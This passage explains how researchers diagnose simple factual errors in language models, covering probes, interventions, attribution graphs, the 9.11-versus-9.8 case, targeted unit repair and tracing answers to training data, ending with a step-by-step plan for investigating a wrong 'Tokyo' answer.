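Suppose researchers want to know whether the condition "in America" reaches the point where the model picks a city. They write several hundred questions such as "What is the best museum city in France?", about half of them naming America. For each question, they record the model's representation at the last token before the answer. They then adjust *w* and *b* in this formula until *p* is close to 1 for the questions about America and close to 0 for the others:

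*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the recorded representation, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The expression *w* · *h* multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then test the probe on new questions. If it is nearly always right, the representation contains information about the condition.

A model may not use the information that a probe decodes from it. *RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes, about earlier studies of errors, that being able to decode something from a model does not establish that it causes anything. A probe could be 99 percent accurate even if the model's later layers ignore that part of the representation. The probe could also have learned to read something else, for instance if more of the American questions happened to be about barbecue.

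### Changing a signal

To find out whether a signal matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They might set the signal to zero, or use a technique called patching, which copies the signal's value from a question the model gets right into a run where the model goes wrong.

Such an experiment gives causal evidence because the researchers choose the signal's value. In a probe study, the signal and the answer could both depend on something else, such as the wording of the question. Researchers keep the wording the same in an intervention, so if the answer changes, the altered signal must have caused the change. The swap of Texas for California in the Dallas experiment was one such test.

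Using only one kind of intervention can miss part of the mechanism, a problem that *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses. Suppose two signals can each rule out foreign cities on their own. Suppressing either one changes nothing, because the other still rules them out, and researchers might conclude that neither matters. They can detect these signals by disabling both and then restoring one at a time. If the model needs both signals together, suppressing either one causes the error, but restoring only one doesn't fix it. The paper therefore combines suppression and restoration. Backup mechanisms may be common in factual recall, since Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that could produce the same fact in most cases.

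An intervention that corrects the answer doesn't necessarily undo what went wrong. In the invented scores used earlier, Tokyo had a 48 percent probability after the "America" contribution fell to a fifth of its normal value. Restoring that contribution makes New York the top answer again and reduces Tokyo to 8 percent. But halving the points from "best food city" also makes New York the top answer, with 37 percent to Tokyo's 34, although nothing was wrong with those points. Someone who tried only the second intervention could easily blame the food association for an error caused by the weakened "America" contribution.

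### Mapping the steps

Probes and interventions both require a guess about which signal to examine. An attribution graph can supply such guesses.

A single unit in a model's MLPs usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, so its activity is hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the MLPs that has far more units, called features, with only a small fraction active at once. Their largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. People work out what a feature represents, such as Texas, by reading texts that activate it.

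To draw the graph for one prompt, the researchers record which features are active. They hold the model's attention fixed and add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the real model, so that both give exactly the same output on this prompt. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to every later one:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activity of the earlier feature and *w*(*s* → *t*) is the strength of its connection to the later feature. If a feature for "America" has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to a feature that promotes "New York", it adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 points to that feature. A negative connection would subtract points. Software then removes the less important features, typically about nine in ten, and people group and name the rest.

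The graph describes the substitute model, which may reach the same output in a different way from the real model. Each path is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers can test by suppressing or activating features in the real model. These tests often support the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of suppressing the first feature in the real model. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

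Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and report that they gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also warn that their published examples are cases where the method worked.

Ameisen and colleagues used a small 18-layer model to measure how much the graphs miss. When the substitute ran without corrections, its most probable next token matched the model's on only 50 percent of prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. With the corrections added, readable features and words from the prompt supplied about 80 percent of the important inputs to the steps in the graphs. The researchers could trace only about 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt without passing through an unexplained correction.

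The graphs also take a lot of work to understand. Even after the software has simplified it, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but it did not show how the model had picked out 1945. This gap would be a particular problem for explaining the Tokyo error. If a model answered "Tokyo" because its attention heads moved too little information from the word "America", the graph might show a weak connection but not the reason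 for it.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. A recall failure may consist of a feature failing to activate, such as one for "Tokyo is in Japan". To find the inactive feature, researchers would have to compare the food question with a similar prompt that does activate it. They used such pairs to study the signals for known and unknown names.

Findings from one model may not carry over to another. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated earlier experiments on what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, as in older models, the fact and the contrary statement competed. But the researchers couldn't clearly find the specialised attention heads that the earlier experiments had identified. Either the work those heads did is more spread out in Llama, or the researchers' method of reading its layers is unreliable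 on larger models.

Outsiders can now try these methods. The free software library *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs and changes features in any model for which someone has trained a substitute. Neuronpedia, an open platform, offers the same kind of tracing in a browser. It also offers newer tools, including one from 2026 that translates internal signals into ordinary text. These translations are interpretations, so researchers would have to test them by intervention too.

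### Why would a model rank 9.11 above 9.8?

Several models have answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Like the Tokyo answer, this is a simple mistake by systems that can solve much harder problems, and researchers have studied it by looking inside the models.

In 2024 the research organisation Transluce studied the error of judging 9.11 larger than 9.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Its tool takes the neurons (single units in the MLPs) that are active on a prompt, groups them by written descriptions of what usually activates them, and lets the user switch a group off. Some of the active neurons were associated with Bible verses and others with the September 11 attacks. In the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, so an association with verses could favour the wrong answer. With such neurons switched off, the model could answer correctly.

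According to a comment on *Introducing Transluce: a letter from the founders*, a user repeated the procedure after Llama answered that there were no Rs in "berry". The active neurons included groups related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed these neurons, the model counted two. The result concerns only one question, and the comment doesn't say whether suppressing unrelated neurons would have worked as well.

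Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the 9.11 error in the same model depended on the layout of the prompt. The model always got the question wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always got it right in a plainer layout that ended with "Answer:". Sandoval could therefore copy signals from a successful run into a failing one.

In layer 10 of the model's 32 layers, layout tokens accounted for 76 percent of the attention heads' output in the failing version and 59 percent in the successful one. This difference suggested that the tokens might be causing the error, but when Sandoval varied their share between 40 and 60 percent, the error was unaffected. The test didn't reach the 76 percent seen in the failing version, so it doesn't completely rule them out as a cause.

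The error was repaired at an earlier layer than the one where it became visible. The successful and failing runs clearly diverged at layer 25, but copying whole layers from around there produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a successful run into a failing one made the model give the right answer every time, and copying in the opposite direction made it give the wrong one.

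The evidence for these results is limited. Sandoval repeated the tests 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the same prompt gives nearly the same output each time, so 1,000 successes are closer to one observation than to 1,000. Sandoval also tried five pairs of numbers. The model failed on two of them, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. Yet the paper states that the repair succeeds whenever the error occurs. It also claims that the even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and the odd-numbered ones don't. That would be a remarkable discovery about transformers, and it needs much more evidence.

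Nobody has explained why the layout changes what the attention heads do. Sandoval cites a further explanation from Levy and Geva, who found that models represent numbers digit by digit instead of by value. A model that compares the parts after the decimal point as whole numbers would put 11 above 8.

These explanations may all be partly right. A digit-by-digit representation could make the mistake possible, associations with Bible verses could make it more likely, and the layout could determine whether the model corrects it. Each successful repair shows that the altered signals can affect the answer. To learn how much each factor contributes, researchers would have to intervene on all of them in the same runs, across many pairs of numbers.

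### Finding the units behind an error

Liu, Yu and colleagues try to find and repair the parts of a model involved in a recurring error. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got wrong and had another language model correct the answers with as few changes as possible. They then used an automatic search to find a small set of MLP units whose suppression would make the corrected answers more likely without spoiling the model's right answers to other problems. Next, the model wrote its own answers with units suppressed, and the search adjusted the set according to how good those answers were. Finally, the search restored any units that didn't need to be suppressed.

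Suppressing less than half a percent of the units raised Qwen's accuracy from 0–4 percent to 76–94 percent on five types of problem that it had almost always got wrong. On five types that Llama had trouble with, accuracy rose from 1–36 percent to 92–95 percent.

To check whether the search could have fixed these problems with any set of units, the researchers ran the same optimisation on ten random sets of the same size, for two types of problem per model. Average accuracy was at most 13.5 percent with the random sets, against 90 to 95 percent with the chosen sets. This is strong evidence that the chosen units are related to the errors.

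However, the accuracy figures cover whole collections of problems, including those used in the search. Rewording the problems is a harder test. With the same units suppressed, accuracy on reworded problems rose by an average of 46 percentage points for Llama but only 15 for Qwen. On one type of problem, about averages that leave out the lowest value, accuracy rose from 4 to 94 percent in the original wording but only from 3 to 16 percent in the new wording. Much of the repair seems to depend on the wording, especially for Qwen.

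Liu and colleagues also retrained only the units they had found, using a mixed set of errors. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80 to 91 percent, compared with 88 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's rose from 73 to 77 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 50 percent.

These repairs don't settle whether locating a fact in a model helps with editing it. In 2023 Hase and colleagues reported that the layers where a causal test located a fact were a poor guide to which layers' weights to edit to change it. *RESCUE* doesn't contradict this, because it selects units by testing whether suppressing them fixes the error. Suppressing those units may counteract an error that begins elsewhere in the model.

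The method also needs many examples of the same mistake, so one screenshot isn't enough. To apply it to the "Tokyo" answer, researchers would need a collection of questions that name a country but that the model answers with a famous city in a different country.

### Searching the training text

Even a complete account of the signals that led the model to answer "Tokyo" would not show where it learned them. The simplest way to look for a source is to search the training text for the words of the answer.

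*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training text for the longest stretches of a model's output that appear there word for word, then ranks the documents that contain them. The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

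Exact matching works poorly when the wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15. Every new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared.

An exact search of the training data for the one-word answer "Tokyo" would return every document that mentions the city. A longer reply, such as "Tokyo is widely regarded as America's best food city", would narrow the search. A matching passage would be a good lead, but it might have had no effect on the model.

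Researchers try to measure that effect with influence estimates. During training, each passage shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that makes the passage more probable. If a passage's shift points in nearly the same direction as the shift that would make "Tokyo" a more probable answer, the passage probably helped to produce that answer. Grosse and colleagues applied this idea to models with billions of weights in 2023. Because the calculations require so much computation, such work had by then searched only part of the training text and covered fewer than 100 outputs.

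Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched everything that their 8-billion-weight model had read in pretraining, which was 365 million passages of web text. Their score for the influence of passage *m* on answer *q* is:

influence(*m*, *q*) = *g*(*m*) · *g*(*q*)

Here *g* is the direction of the shift, which the researchers compressed to about 65,000 numbers, corrected for effects common to many texts and scaled to a length of 1. Two shifts in the same direction score 1, unrelated shifts score about 0, and opposite shifts score −1. Storing the compressed shifts for all the passages took 87 terabytes.

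The researchers tested the estimates on about 5,400 facts. For each fact, they took the ten passages with the highest scores, trained the finished model for one more step on each passage separately, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average rise was 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 points for the ten passages that an ordinary keyword search ranked highest.

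Yet the keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact. Its top ten results included at least one such passage for 85 percent of the facts, compared with 52 percent for the influence estimates. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, one more training step raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52 points when it used sentences known to state the fact, and by 0.90 points when it used sentences chosen for their influence.

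The passages that most influence a model towards an answer therefore often don't state it. Many influential passages contained only part of the question or the answer. Chang and colleagues think these may strengthen general expectations, for example that the answer to a question about a city is often "New York". In one case, the right answer was that a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, and the most influential passage was about a California professor with the same first name. The influential passages and those stating the answer overlapped more in larger models and in models with more training, so the gap may be smaller in today's chatbots.

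The researchers also traced 1,592 wrong answers to the training passages that most influenced them. For 28.5 percent of these answers, at least one of the top passages supported the answer, often because the answer was defensible. For example, the model said that Ricky Gervais works as an actor, while the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information. In one case, it answered that the word "Présent" was English, and an influential passage contained repeated notices that an entry was "only available in" English and other languages.

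By analogy, the passages that contributed most to the answer "Tokyo" might be restaurant reviews that never mention America. Influence estimates could identify such reviews, which someone searching for the false claim would miss.

The estimates are less informative for very common facts, because a model learns these early and further passages hardly shift its weights by the end of training. When the model correctly answered that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top-scoring passage was about a podcast that discussed the film *Happy Gilmore*. The same could happen with a fact as common as Tokyo's location.

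One more training step also only approximates how the model would have answered if it had never been trained on the passage. To find that out, researchers would have to train it again without the passage, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they left out a whole group of documents.

### An investigation of the Tokyo answer

Tests that use only a chatbot's answers can narrow down the candidates. The following experiments could go further.

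1. **Recover the input.** The company would look up the model version, the settings and everything the model received, including hidden instructions, saved notes and web pages. The user could supply only the visible conversation.

2. **Replay it and remove parts.** The company would run the same input again and record the probability of "Tokyo", then take out the earlier messages, the web pages and the instructions one at a time. With access to the probabilities, a fall from 4 percent to 1 percent shows up after two runs. Someone who could only count answers would need hundreds of tries to detect it reliably.

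3. **Look for the condition and the fact.** Researchers would ask the model where Tokyo is, in a separate conversation. They would then use a probe and an attribution graph to compare the failing question with reworded versions that the model answers correctly. The company could do this, and so could anyone else if the weights were public.

4. **Change the signals.** The same people would strengthen the signal for "America" in the failing run and weaken it in a successful one. They would do the reverse with the link between Tokyo and good food. They should write down their predictions beforehand, make equally large changes to random signals for comparison, and try related questions, such as whether the model names Milan as the best fashion city in America.

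5. **Find the stage of training.** If the error appears only after post-training, the example answers or rewards are likelier causes than the web text. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses a suitable design, comparing Llama models before and after post-training. Each pair has the same architecture, so differences in behaviour must come from changes to the weights. This step requires both versions of the model.

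6. **Remove the suspected text.** A text search and influence estimates would produce a list of passages. Researchers would then train the model again without them, and once more without an equal number of unrelated passages. Only someone with the training data could do this. Since nobody is likely to retrain a large commercial model over one answer, they would probably use a smaller model or restart from a version saved partway through training.

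A cause would be well established if weakening one signal inside the model produced the error, restoring the signal removed the error, and training without certain passages prevented the model from developing the problem. The tests on the signal would be enough to show what went wrong inside the model during that answer, while the training test concerns how the model came to be that way.

Investigators can't get past the first step for the original answer, because nobody has identified the model that gave it. Outsiders could run the other steps on Olmo 3, but they would first have to find a version of the food question that it gets wrong. Simon Willison noted on his weblog in 2025 that the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 with its full training data, its training process and versions saved during training. The chatbot that said "Tokyo" might still have gone wrong for a different reason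 than Olmo 3 did.
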